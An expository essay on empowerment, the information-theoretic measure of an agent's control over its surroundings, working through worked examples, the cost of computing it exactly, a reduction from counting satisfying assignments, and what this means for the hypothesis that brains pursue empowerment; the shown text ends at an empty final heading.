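# Why empowerment is hard to compute, and what a brain could compute instead

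## What empowerment measures and why its cost matters

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its surroundings. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a program. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, and its unit is the bit. An agent with one bit of empowerment can choose reliably between two distinguishable futures, and an agent with two bits can choose between four. An agent whose actions make no difference has zero bits. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced the idea in 2005. Researchers have since used empowerment as a goal for artificial agents that have no set task, and have proposed that it motivates animals and people when nothing more urgent does.

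The hypothesis about animals has a practical difficulty because computing empowerment exactly takes a great deal of calculation, and a brain has little time and energy for it.

### From counting options to measuring information

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for what some of the things that living creatures seek have in common. More sugar keeps a bacterium alive longer, so it can reach more places. Higher social status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and more money in the bank gives a person more opportunities. Each gain widens the range of things the agent could do next. Players of the board game Othello use a similar idea called mobility, the number of moves open to a player, to help judge who has the better position.

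A good measure of control has to count the distinguishable results an agent can bring about and give less weight to unreliable ones. Counting the available actions would be a poor measure, because several actions can have the same result and a single action can have different results. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), a companion paper by the same three researchers, gives the extreme case of an agent with a hundred actions whose results all look the same to it. That agent has no control, whereas one that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable states can choose between two futures.

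Information theory already had such a measure. In its standard picture a sender puts in a signal X and a receiver gets a signal Y, which may differ from X because of noise. The channel between them is the table of probabilities of each output given each input. The entropy of Y, written H(Y), is the receiver's uncertainty about Y before it arrives. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a fair choice among eight things has three bits, and a foregone conclusion has zero. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows what the sender put in. The difference between the two is the mutual information, the number of bits that one variable tells about the other:

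I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Mutual information depends on the source distribution, which is the probability that the sender uses each input. A sender who always transmits the same signal conveys no information, however good the channel. Channel capacity is the mutual information under the source distribution that maximizes it, so it depends only on the channel.

Capacity also has a direction, which mutual information lacks. People carry umbrellas on rainy days, so we can learn as much about rain from umbrellas as about umbrellas from rain, but nobody controls the weather by carrying one. The introductory survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) therefore requires a causal table, whose probabilities describe what happens when the agent itself sets the action, independently of everything else. Correlations from past behaviour are not enough unless one can rule out a common cause.

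### The definition

Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's next n actions as the input to a channel and the situation n steps later as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel. For an agent that starts in state s,

E(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₙ | s)

Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, Sₙ is the state after the last action, and p(aⁿ) is a source distribution over sequences. E(s) is the largest mutual information between Aⁿ and Sₙ that any source distribution can produce starting from state s, so finding it requires a search over source distributions.

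The number n is the horizon. Anything that the agent's actions cannot affect within n steps leaves the value unchanged. The actions are open-loop, so the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and carries it out without responding to what it observes. This keeps the mathematics simple because each sequence can be treated as a single input. In a closed-loop version, later actions may depend on what the agent observes along the way, so an agent that sees it has slipped on a slippery floor can correct its next step. Salge and colleagues expected the closed-loop version to make little difference in most scenarios while requiring much more computation. Some recent work has nevertheless adopted it, including *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) and *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026).

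The 2005 papers used the agent's sensor reading as the output, whereas the formula above uses the state of the world. The two versions agree when the sensors show the full state, but otherwise the sensor version excludes any control that the agent could never notice. Klyubin and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that could push a box around an open grid. If the agent perceived the box, its empowerment over five steps rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because there it could bring about different combinations of its own position and the box's. Empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere if the agent did not perceive the box.

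Empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv suggest imagining that the agent's controller is removed and studying the "empty shell" that remains, which is the agent's body in its surroundings. A person who will certainly sit still all afternoon has the same empowerment as a restless person in the same chair with the same abilities. The maximisation in the formula is a device for scoring the state, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes it, and does not predict what the agent will do.

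Some researchers now use separate names for the two quantities, as *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) does. Potential empowerment, the quantity in the formula, is the most control an agent could exert from a state. Effective empowerment is the control that a particular policy, or way of choosing actions, does exert. *Active Inference* (2026) also calls empowerment objective if the table of probabilities is the true one and subjective if the table holds the agent's own beliefs. Subjective empowerment is therefore the control the agent believes it has. Any estimate made inside a brain would have to be subjective, since the brain has only its own model to work from.

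An agent seeks empowerment by moving to the state with the highest E(s). Klyubin and colleagues tried this on a standard problem in control engineering, a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The controller could push the cart left or right with a fixed force. At each step it worked out the state that each push would lead to, calculated the empowerment of that state over the next ten steps, and chose the push with the higher value. It balanced the pole, although it was never given that goal. Empowerment is higher near the vertical, where the controller can still bring the pole to many different angles, and drops to zero once the pole leans so far that no sequence of pushes changes where it ends up.

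### A grid without noise

In a deterministic world, where every action sequence leads to exactly one state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. The sequence determines the outcome, so the conditional entropy is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. With K reachable states, this entropy is largest when they are all equally likely, and it then equals log₂ K. The agent can always make them equally likely by dividing the probability among its sequences so that each reachable state receives 1/K.

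An agent on a 5×5 grid has five actions. It can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. With a horizon of two, the agent has 25 action sequences. From the centre they lead to only 13 different cells, because many of them end in the same place (north then east, for example, and east then north). The agent's empowerment there is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. From a corner, the walls block many moves and the agent can reach only 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits. Empowerment in the other cells is between these two values.

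| Starting cell | Cells within two steps | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 |
| Edge, next to a corner | 8 | 3.00 |
| Middle of an edge | 9 | 3.17 |
| One step in from a corner, diagonally | 11 | 3.46 |
| Next to the centre | 12 | 3.58 |
| Centre | 13 | 3.70 |

An agent that starts in a corner and always steps to the neighbouring cell with the highest value passes through cells at 3.00, 3.46 and 3.58 bits and reaches the centre on its fourth move. It stays there because every neighbouring cell has a lower value.

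The grid also shows how the source distribution affects mutual information. If the agent in the centre picks each of its 25 sequences equally often, the outcomes are not equally likely, because five sequences return it to the centre and only one takes it two cells due north. The mutual information is then 3.54 bits, slightly below the 3.70 bits that the best distribution gives. An agent that always goes north twice has an effective empowerment of zero because its outcome is certain, but its potential empowerment is still 3.70 bits.

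Empowerment calculated over a short horizon can carry some information about an agent's wider prospects. In a walled maze of 10×10 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to every other cell. This does not hold in general, because, as Salge and colleagues point out, the world may change completely just beyond the horizon. They add that nobody has worked out in which kinds of world the local value is a good guide.

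A longer horizon doesn't always help either. With a horizon of eight steps on the 5×5 grid, the agent can reach all 25 cells from anywhere, so every cell scores 4.64 bits and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. The horizon has to suit the size of the world, and the definition of empowerment doesn't specify it.

### A switch with noise

Actions in the real world sometimes fail. A two-way switch, for example, might go to the position the agent chooses 90% of the time and to the other position 10% of the time. Because the agent can reach both positions, counting reachable states would give it one bit, which overstates its control.

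*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes empowerment as the variety of outcomes minus the unpredictability of each action's result. If the agent chooses "up" and "down" equally often, the switch ends up in each position half the time, so the outcome has an entropy of one bit. Given the agent's choice, the outcome is still split 90/10, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference is 0.53 bits. By symmetry, no other source distribution gives a larger difference, so this is the agent's empowerment over the switch, roughly half of what it would have with a perfect switch.

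Empowerment depends on how reliably the agent's action determines the outcome. If the switch landed at random whatever the agent chose, empowerment would be zero. If it always went to the opposite position, empowerment would still be one full bit, because the agent could choose the reverse of what it wanted.

Empowerment is easy to compute for the switch because its two actions are symmetric, so we know the best source distribution without searching for it. When an agent has many noisy actions that differ in reliability, there is usually no such shortcut, and researchers find the distribution with an iterative procedure called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

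### The claim about animals and people

Salge and colleagues open their survey by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open and have not worked out how a corkscrew would affect their survival or number of children. Salge and colleagues infer that people rely on some internal substitute for that impossible calculation, and suggest that it has to do with being prepared.

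The evolutionary argument is similar. Natural selection depends on survival and reproduction, which give an organism little to learn from, because a single mistake can kill it and the benefit of a good decision may not show for years. Populations are also finite and often small, so evolution can try only a tiny part of all possible behaviours. Klyubin and colleagues doubted that feedback through death alone could be enough. They proposed that organisms might be guided by a quantity that depends only on the near future and on their own sensing and acting, and that tends to be high in situations that favour later reproduction. This quantity would stand in for distant reproductive success and would keep the same form when a species changed its body or habitat, unlike a built-in taste for one kind of food.

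Empowerment is a plausible candidate for this role partly because a creature that seeks it will avoid dying without needing a separate rule to do so. For a dead animal, all actions have the same result, so its empowerment is zero.

Salge and colleagues call the resulting claim the behavioural empowerment hypothesis. It holds that evolutionary adaptation has produced organisms which "in absence of specific goals behave as if they were maximising their empowerment". The opening condition limits the claim to animals with no pressing need, so a starving animal that heads straight for food is not a counterexample. The words "as if" mean that the hypothesis describes behaviour and leaves open which process in the brain produces it.

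The survey separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong version, the organism computes its empowerment. The survey includes this version for completeness and does not propose it for living things. In the weak version, the organism merely acts as if empowerment drove it, or uses a suitable approximation. Klyubin and colleagues took much the same position in 2008. They thought it unlikely that organisms measure and optimise empowerment directly, and suggested that a tendency towards it might condense over evolutionary time into ordinary drives such as hunger, pain avoidance and temperature regulation.

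The weak version of the hypothesis, as worded, would be true of two different kinds of brain. One roughly estimates how much control it has and prefers situations where the estimate is high. The other makes no such estimate, but its fears and appetites happen to lead it to places with many options. The two could behave alike in familiar surroundings. Salge and colleagues themselves say that the work on empowerment so far is not a conclusive argument for the hypothesis.

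Klyubin and colleagues concede that empowerment is significantly harder to compute than other measures of its kind, because it depends on the effects of actions that the agent never takes. In most of their experiments, they used a model of the world that let them put the agent back in the same situation and try again. An animal cannot go back in this way, so it would have to learn such a model and try out the actions in its head. If no brain can do this even roughly, then animals have only the fears and appetites to guide them.

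Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and the brain's innate drives, concludes in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022) that people have no innate drive for empowerment as such "because it's not realistically computable". Jacob Cannell grants in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that the true channel capacity is infeasible to compute over long horizons, but he holds that evolution still made brains that mostly pursue empowerment, through approximations. Who is right depends on how much computation the exact calculation takes, and on whether any less demanding one that a brain could carry out still measures control.

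## What an exact calculation costs

To compute empowerment exactly, an agent needs a table of the probability that each action sequence leads to each final state. It then has to search for the best source distribution, which takes many passes over the table. Unless the world is simple, the table grows very quickly as the horizon gets longer. Continuous states, hidden states and closed-loop control make both the table and the search larger. An agent that doesn't know how its world works also has to learn the table from experience.

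### Listing the action sequences

An agent with |A| actions has |A|ⁿ action sequences of length n. The grid agent has five actions, so it has 3,125 sequences of five steps and 9,765,625 of ten. On an open grid, the ten-step sequences end in only 221 cells, so an average of about 44,000 sequences lead to each cell.

In a deterministic world whose rules it knows, the agent can find those 221 cells without listing the sequences. It lists the cells it can reach in one action, then the cells it can reach from those with one more action, and so on up to ten actions, removing duplicates from each list. The successive lists hold 5, 13, 25 and eventually 221 cells, and making them takes 3,350 single-step predictions. The agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of 221, or 7.79 bits.

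This works because two routes to the same cell have the same future, so the calculation doesn't need to track which one the agent took. For one starting state, the effort is at most the horizon times the number of actions times the number of states, a bound that grows linearly with the horizon. Empowerment is therefore easy to compute in a small, known, deterministic world.

The method fails when there are too many states to list. Twenty light switches have over a million combinations of positions, and each further switch doubles the number. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier experiments in a deterministic simulated world resembling the building game Minecraft. The agent had 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps, which gives about 15 quadrillion sequences, so the experimenters evaluated only a random sample.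 Merging routes helps less in such a world because the agent can rebuild its surroundings, so different sequences may leave the world in different states.

Noise rules out the shortcut even in a small world. Suppose each move on the grid fails 10% of the time and leaves the agent where it was. An agent that stays put twice always ends at home. One that goes north and then south ends at home 82% of the time, and one cell north or one cell south 9% of the time each. The two sequences would be interchangeable without noise, but now they have different rows in the table, and a list of reachable cells doesn't record the difference.

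The agent can still merge two sequences if they give every cell the same probability. On an open grid with the same failure rate everywhere, the order of the moves doesn't matter, so the ten-step sequences have only 1,001 distinct rows. Walls and slippery patches make the order matter. In the worst case the agent needs all 9,765,625 rows, and with 221 columns the table holds about 2.2 billion numbers.

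### Finding the best source distribution

Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published the standard method for finding a channel's capacity in 1972. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm usually starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. In each round it shifts probability towards the sequences whose results differ most from the average.

A round has three steps. The first works out how likely each final state s is overall, given the current probabilities p(a):

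q(s) = Σₐ p(a) p(s|a)

The next scores each sequence by how far its own results differ from that average:

d(a) = Σₛ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / q(s)]

The last step multiplies each probability by 2 to the power of its score:

new p(a) = p(a) 2^d(a) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The average score, Σₐ p(a) d(a), is the mutual information under the current probabilities. Every starting probability must be above zero, as Salge and colleagues note in their 2013 survey, because a probability of zero stays at zero when multiplied.

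An agent stands at a closed door with a stiff latch. If the agent waits, the door stays shut. If it pulls, the door opens half the time. If both actions are equally likely, the door ends up shut 75% of the time and open 25% of the time. Waiting scores log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. Pulling scores ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.208 bits. The average of the two scores is 0.311 bits.

For the update, the algorithm multiplies 0.5 by 2^0.415 to get 0.667 for waiting, and 0.5 by 2^0.208 to get 0.577 for pulling. Dividing both by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.536 and 0.464. Pulling loses some probability because its result is unpredictable. Further rounds continue in the same direction:

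| Updates made | Probability of pulling | Score of waiting (bits) | Score of pulling (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

In the limit the two scores are equal. At any optimum, every sequence in use has a score equal to the capacity, and no unused sequence has a higher one. The capacity always lies between the average score and the highest, so after three updates it must be between 0.321 and 0.345 bits. A user can therefore choose a tolerance in advance and stop once these two bounds differ by no more than that. *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (2026) describes this use of the algorithm.

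*A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) describes the same algorithm as alternating between two guesses. One is the inverse model, which gives the probability of each action given the result. The other is the source distribution, which the algorithm adjusts to favour actions that can be identified from their results using the inverse model. If the agent at the door starts with equal probabilities, a shut door means there is a 2/3 probability that it waited, and an open door means it must have pulled. The resulting weights are the same as before. Waiting gets 2/3, or 0.667, and pulling gets the geometric mean of its probabilities given a shut and an open door, 1/3 and 1, which is 0.577.

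The number of rounds the algorithm needs depends on the channel. *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis, 2024) gives the classical guarantee that after t rounds the error is at most of the order of log(m)/t, where m is the number of inputs. For the ten-step grid, log₂ m is 23.2, so the error is guaranteed to fall below 0.01 bits after about 2,300 rounds. Doubling the horizon only doubles this number of rounds, but it squares the number of sequences. Each round has to go through the whole table, so long horizons take more time mainly because each round takes much longer.

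The algorithm often converges much faster than the guaranteed rate. If there is only one best distribution, and every input it leaves out is worse than those it uses, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. In the door example, the probability's distance from its limit of 0.4 falls by a little over a third each round. If an unused input is exactly as good as those in use, the error may shrink only in proportion to 1/t. Fasoulakis and colleagues argue that even then, the number of rounds needed to get within any fixed error ε grows only with the logarithm of log(m)/ε.

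Empowerment requires only the capacity, not the distribution that achieves it, which makes it easier to compute. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (2022) points out that Arimoto could bound how fast the distribution converges only under certain conditions. Much of the table is also unnecessary. There is always a best distribution that uses no more inputs than there are outputs, so 221 sequences would be enough on the ten-step grid, but the agent cannot tell beforehand which 221.

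### Repeating the calculation for every state

An agent that uses empowerment to choose its actions needs to know the empowerment of every state it might move to next. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) computes exact values for small channels with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, but uses a fixed subset of states when there are too many to cover.

Many other measures of a state's long-term worth are easier to compute because they are recursive. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect reward, the Bellman equation defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states that follow. A computer can start with rough values for all states and repeatedly correct each one using the values of its neighbours. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, note that empowerment has no such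 recursion and that it must be computed separately for each state.

Suppose an agent on the grid knows that it could reach 13 cells within two steps from each of the five cells it can occupy next. Within three steps, it could reach as few as 13 cells if those five sets are identical, or as many as 65 if they don't overlap. On an open grid, it can reach 25. The empowerment values of the neighbouring cells don't include how much the sets overlap, so the agent needs the sets or, with noise, the full probabilities.

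Leibfried and colleagues obtain a Bellman equation for the discounted sum of one-step empowerment along the agent's future path, and prove that every state has a unique value. This sum differs from the capacity of a single channel over n steps, but they observe that states with many possible successors still score highly.

### Continuous states

If actions and states are continuous, the sums in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm become integrals. Salge and colleagues knew of no general formula for the capacity of a continuous channel when they wrote their survey, and they say that even approximating these integrals takes a great deal of computation.

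Without noise, empowerment can be infinite. If an action is a real number and the next state copies it exactly, the agent can encode any number of digits in the state, so the capacity is infinite. In a computer simulation, which stores only finitely many digits, empowerment is finite but nearly the same in every state, so it can't be used to tell which states are better. This is because almost every action sequence ends in a slightly different number, which makes empowerment close to the logarithm of the number of sequences.

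Researchers therefore have to assume some noise, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does by adding it to the simulated sensors. An agent's calculated empowerment then depends partly on how precise the modeller assumes its senses to be. In the simplest case, with one continuous action of limited power and bell-shaped noise, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/N), where P is the power of the action and N is the power of the noise. The capacity is 2 bits if P is 15 times N, and 4 bits if P is 255 times N.

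Dividing the continuous range into bins makes the sums finite again but can create false differences between states. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the experimenter rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 and 1.2, which both round to 1, so it seems to have no control. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 and 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it seems to have one bit of control, even though the line is the same everywhere. Finer bins reduce the problem but make the table larger.

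### Hidden states

An agent that cannot see everything relevant has to calculate from its beliefs. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote worked through a small case in which an agent lives on a 5×5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source is either full or empty, and the agent can tell which only by standing on it. The agent can store up to 30 units of energy, uses one unit with every step, and dies at zero.

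The agent's empowerment depends on which cell it is in, how much energy it has and how likely it thinks each of the two sources is to be full. Since a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote rounded each of these two beliefs to the nearest tenth, which gives 121 combinations. With 25 cells and 31 energy levels, that makes 93,775 problems. For each one, they listed all 3,125 five-step action sequences, worked out the probabilities of what the agent would observe at the end, and ran about 50 rounds of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Rounding the beliefs to the nearest hundredth would have multiplied the number of problems by about 84.

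Mylonas and Moreno-Bote considered that a horizon of ten steps required too much computation. The food sources are eight moves apart, so with the shorter horizon they used, an agent at one source could not take the other into account, and it stayed near the one it had reached. They attribute this to the short horizon, which is plausible, but they did not run the longer one to check. They also compared empowerment with two other motives, one of which values variety in the agent's future paths. Both of these other motives have Bellman equations, and the same computer could plan for them with an effective horizon of about 100 steps.

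### Closed-loop control

In a known deterministic world, an agent loses nothing by fixing its whole action sequence in advance, because it can predict everything it will observe. With noise or hidden states, open-loop empowerment can understate the agent's control. Salge and colleagues cite an example by Capdepuy in which feedback increases empowerment.

The most direct way to include feedback is to treat each complete strategy as one input to the channel. A strategy specifies an action for every series of observations the agent might make. If each step can produce one of two observations, a ten-step strategy has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations. With five possible actions in each situation, there are 5^1023 strategies, a number with 716 digits.

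Directed information makes it possible to calculate closed-loop empowerment without listing every policy. It is a variant of mutual information, introduced by James Massey, that measures the influence of actions on later states. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses it to define closed-loop empowerment, with the agent's whole path as the output of the channel. The agent then optimises the probability of each action given the history so far. This is a far smaller problem than listing every policy, but it still grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions and two observations, there are a billion possible histories before the tenth action, compared with fewer than ten million open-loop sequences of ten actions.

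### Learning the channel from experience

All these calculations start from known probabilities, which an animal has to learn. Learning them may be the easiest part in a small world that the animal can observe fully. The 5×5 grid has only 125 combinations of cell and action. An agent that tries each combination often enough can learn what each action does in each cell, then work out the results of longer sequences without trying them.

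An agent in a large world may never be in the same state twice. It could then try to estimate mutual information directly from a record of what it did and what followed. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on what any such estimate can guarantee.

Their theorem concerns methods that take N independent samples of two variables and return a lower bound on their mutual information. The bound must hold with a probability of at least 99%, whatever the distribution of the two variables. For any such method and any distribution, if N is at least 50, the bound returned is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96% (a nat is 1.44 bits). With a million samples, this limit is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. To guarantee 100 bits, a method would need about 92 trillion samples.

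The reason is related to the birthday problem, in which a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. Repeats become likely once the number of draws approaches the square root of the number of possibilities. If N draws contain no repeats, the number of possibilities may be unlimited or only a few times N², and any guarantee has to hold for the smaller number. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so the most that can be guaranteed is about log N², or 2 log N.

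McAllester and Stratos also prove a stricter limit of ln N for a related problem, in which the method knows one of two distributions perfectly and has samples only from the other. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) likewise says that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information. Each additional bit doubles the number of samples needed under the ln N limit and multiplies it by about 1.4 under the 2 ln N + 5 limit.

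*Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2019) cites this result to explain why methods that estimate empowerment by sampling work only in low-dimensional spaces. But the limit matters only when there is a lot of information to measure. An agent with five actions and ten steps can have at most 23.2 bits of empowerment, and on the open grid it has 7.79. With only 50 samples, the limit is already 18.5 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a useful guarantee from 50 samples, though it doesn't show that 50 are enough.

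The theorem also does not rule out estimates that come without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose one that fits separate models to the two entropies in the formula for mutual information and subtracts one from the other. In a test on artificial data with a true value of 106.3 nats, it gave 104.2. A popular rival method gave at most 4.85, the natural logarithm of 128, which was the number of samples it received at each training step. The test was generous because the researchers used the true value to tune every method. On randomly shuffled pairs of news articles, their own method gave −2.4 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative.

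An agent that investigates its own control also has the advantage of choosing the actions itself, so it knows their probabilities and therefore their entropy. It only has to estimate how uncertain the action remains once the result is known, and McAllester and Stratos show that a modest number of samples can give a reliable upper bound on this kind of uncertainty.

Suppose an agent picks uniformly at random among 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, so its choice has exactly 100 bits of entropy. Before collecting any samples, it fixes an inverse model that guesses the sequence from the result. If the model gives the right sequence a probability of 99% in each of 1,000 independent trials, and spreads the other 1% evenly over the rest, a standard statistical bound puts the mutual information above 94 bits with 99% confidence. Someone who had the same 1,000 samples but knew nothing about how the agent chose could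 guarantee a lower bound of no more than about 27 bits. The agent would still have to find such an accurate inverse model, and the theorem does not establish how much experience that takes.

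## What computational hardness implies about brains

The resource demands described so far are specific to particular methods, and a better method might avoid them. Computer scientists call a problem "intractable" only if every method for solving it needs resources that grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem's description.

Researchers often describe empowerment as intractable or too demanding to compute without proving that it is intractable. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), for example, calls the usual calculation "computationally very expensive" and unsuitable for a robot in operation. That description applies to one method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with sampled estimates, for which the paper proposes a faster replacement. A proof of intractability would be much firmer support for Byrnes's view that empowerment is not realistically computable.

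There seems to be no published proof that empowerment itself is hard to compute, but researchers in computer security have proved closely related results. They treat a program as a channel from a secret input to a visible output, and ask how much of the secret the output can reveal. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) shows that the capacity of a deterministic program is the logarithm of its number of possible outputs. The same formula gives empowerment in a deterministic world, with the action sequence in place of the secret. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) proves that, for simple programs with no loops and only true-or-false variables, a fast way to tell which of two programs has the larger capacity would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any logical formula. A follow-up, *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011), proves a similar result for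 checking whether measures modelled on capacity stay below a given limit.

### Empowerment as a counting problem

The construction below applies the same idea to empowerment. It is the author's own illustration, not a published theorem. It starts from a logical formula, such as "(x1 or x2) and x3", in which each variable is true or false. An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true.

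The satisfiability problem is to decide whether any assignment satisfies a given formula. It is NP-hard, which means an efficient method for it would also give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Counting the satisfying assignments is at least as hard, because the count shows whether there are any.

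Imagine an agent at a machine with m blank memory cells and two buttons. Each of the first m presses writes "true" or "false" into the next cell. With the last press, the agent either submits the assignment or discards it. The machine keeps a submitted assignment that satisfies the formula, and in every other case it wipes the memory. After m + 1 presses, the memory therefore holds either a satisfying assignment or nothing. If N assignments satisfy the formula, the agent can reach N + 1 states. The machine is deterministic, so the agent's empowerment is

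E = log₂(N + 1)

The formula "(x1 or x2) and x3" is true when x3 is true and at least one of x1 and x2 is true. Three of the eight possible assignments satisfy it. The agent can make 16 different sequences of four presses. Three of them leave a satisfying assignment in memory, and the other 13 leave the memory blank. So the agent can reach four states, and its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

Anyone who knows the empowerment E can calculate the formula's number of solutions, N = 2^E − 1. Knowing E to slightly more than m binary places is enough to distinguish the possible values of N. Computing empowerment exactly is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of a formula.

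This hardness is consistent with the earlier finding that empowerment is easy to compute in a small, known, deterministic world, because that finding measured effort against the number of states, while this result measures it against the length of the machine's description. Effort that grows in proportion to the number of states is manageable with 25 cells. But a machine with 100 memory cells has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, even though its description, which consists of the formula and the rules for the buttons, is short.

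The agent knows the whole formula but still has no quick way to work out what it can achieve. Its problem is therefore different from that of someone facing an ordinary combination lock, who doesn't know the mechanism.

The formula machine is hard because its table of probabilities is so large, not because the search for the best source distribution is hard. *Playing Games with Multiple Access Channels* (2019) points out that, for a single sender, this search is a convex program, a type of problem without misleading local peaks. For one agent with a complete table, the search takes a reasonable time relative to the table's size. It becomes NP-hard when two senders share a channel and have to choose their signals independently.

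### Why approximation fails in the worst case

Even approximating empowerment is hard, though a brain probably doesn't need its value to many binary places. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the agent at the machine can only end with a blank memory, so its empowerment is zero. If at least one does, its empowerment is at least one bit. Any method that guarantees an error of less than half a bit can tell these cases apart, and so decide satisfiability. Guaranteeing an answer within a factor of ten is no easier, because the method must still return zero whenever the true value is zero.

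Allowing a much larger guaranteed error does not make the problem easier. Suppose the agent gets k more presses after a successful submission, and each press stores one more bit. After a failure, these presses do nothing. The agent can now reach N × 2ᵏ + 1 states. Its empowerment is still zero if the formula has no solution, but otherwise it is more than k bits. A method with a guaranteed error below k/2 bits would therefore decide satisfiability.

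With 100 variables and 10,000 extra presses, that threshold is 5,000 bits. The agent makes 10,101 presses in all, so its empowerment must lie between 0 and 10,101 bits. Always guessing the midpoint, 5,050.5 bits, would therefore never be wrong by more than 5,050.5 bits. Unless satisfiability can be solved efficiently, no efficient method can guarantee a much smaller error than that.

Random sampling has the same problem. If a formula with 30 variables has a single solution, only one sequence in about 2.1 billion writes that solution and submits it. An agent that tried a million random sequences would almost certainly see only a blank memory and would conclude that it had no control.

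Some quantities are hard to compute exactly but easier to approximate than empowerment. In *Bad-Policy Density*, Abel, Allen and colleagues (2021) study the fraction of an agent's possible policies that earn no more than a given amount of reward. They prove that computing this fraction exactly is as hard as counting solutions, but testing a random sample of policies estimates it to within any fixed error. Missing one policy in two billion barely changes the estimate. Empowerment, however, gives a state the same weight whether one action sequence reaches it or a billion do.

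The formula machine has no noise, and its agent gains nothing from feedback. *PSPACE hardness of approximating the capacity of Markoff channels with noiseless feedback* (Agarwal, 2017) suggests that noise and useful feedback together could make empowerment even harder to compute. Agarwal studies channels whose state changes over time and whose sender sees every output. He proves that approximating their capacity to within a constant error is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The setting resembles closed-loop empowerment, but Agarwal's capacity is a long-run rate per use of the channel, so the proof doesn't carry over directly.

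### The tractable-cognition thesis

Applying these results to brains requires a premise about what brains can do. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) examines the proposal that computational tractability constrains human cognitive capacities, because minds and brains have finite resources. If the thesis is true, psychologists can reject a theory that requires people to solve an intractable problem, even if the theory fits the behaviour observed so far.

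Under the stricter form of the thesis, called P-Cognition, people have only those capacities that take at most polynomial time (*Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*). The looser form, FPT-Cognition, also allows problems that are hard in general but become manageable when some feature of the input, called the parameter, is small. FPT stands for "fixed-parameter tractable", which means that the time may grow exponentially with the parameter but only polynomially with the size of everything else.

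In its strict form, the argument against empowerment is that computing it is intractable and brains do only what is tractable, so brains do not compute it. This rules out the strong version of the behavioural empowerment hypothesis as a claim about every possible world. It does not seem to rule out the weak version, which holds only that animals behave as if they were maximising empowerment.

### Whether "as if" helps

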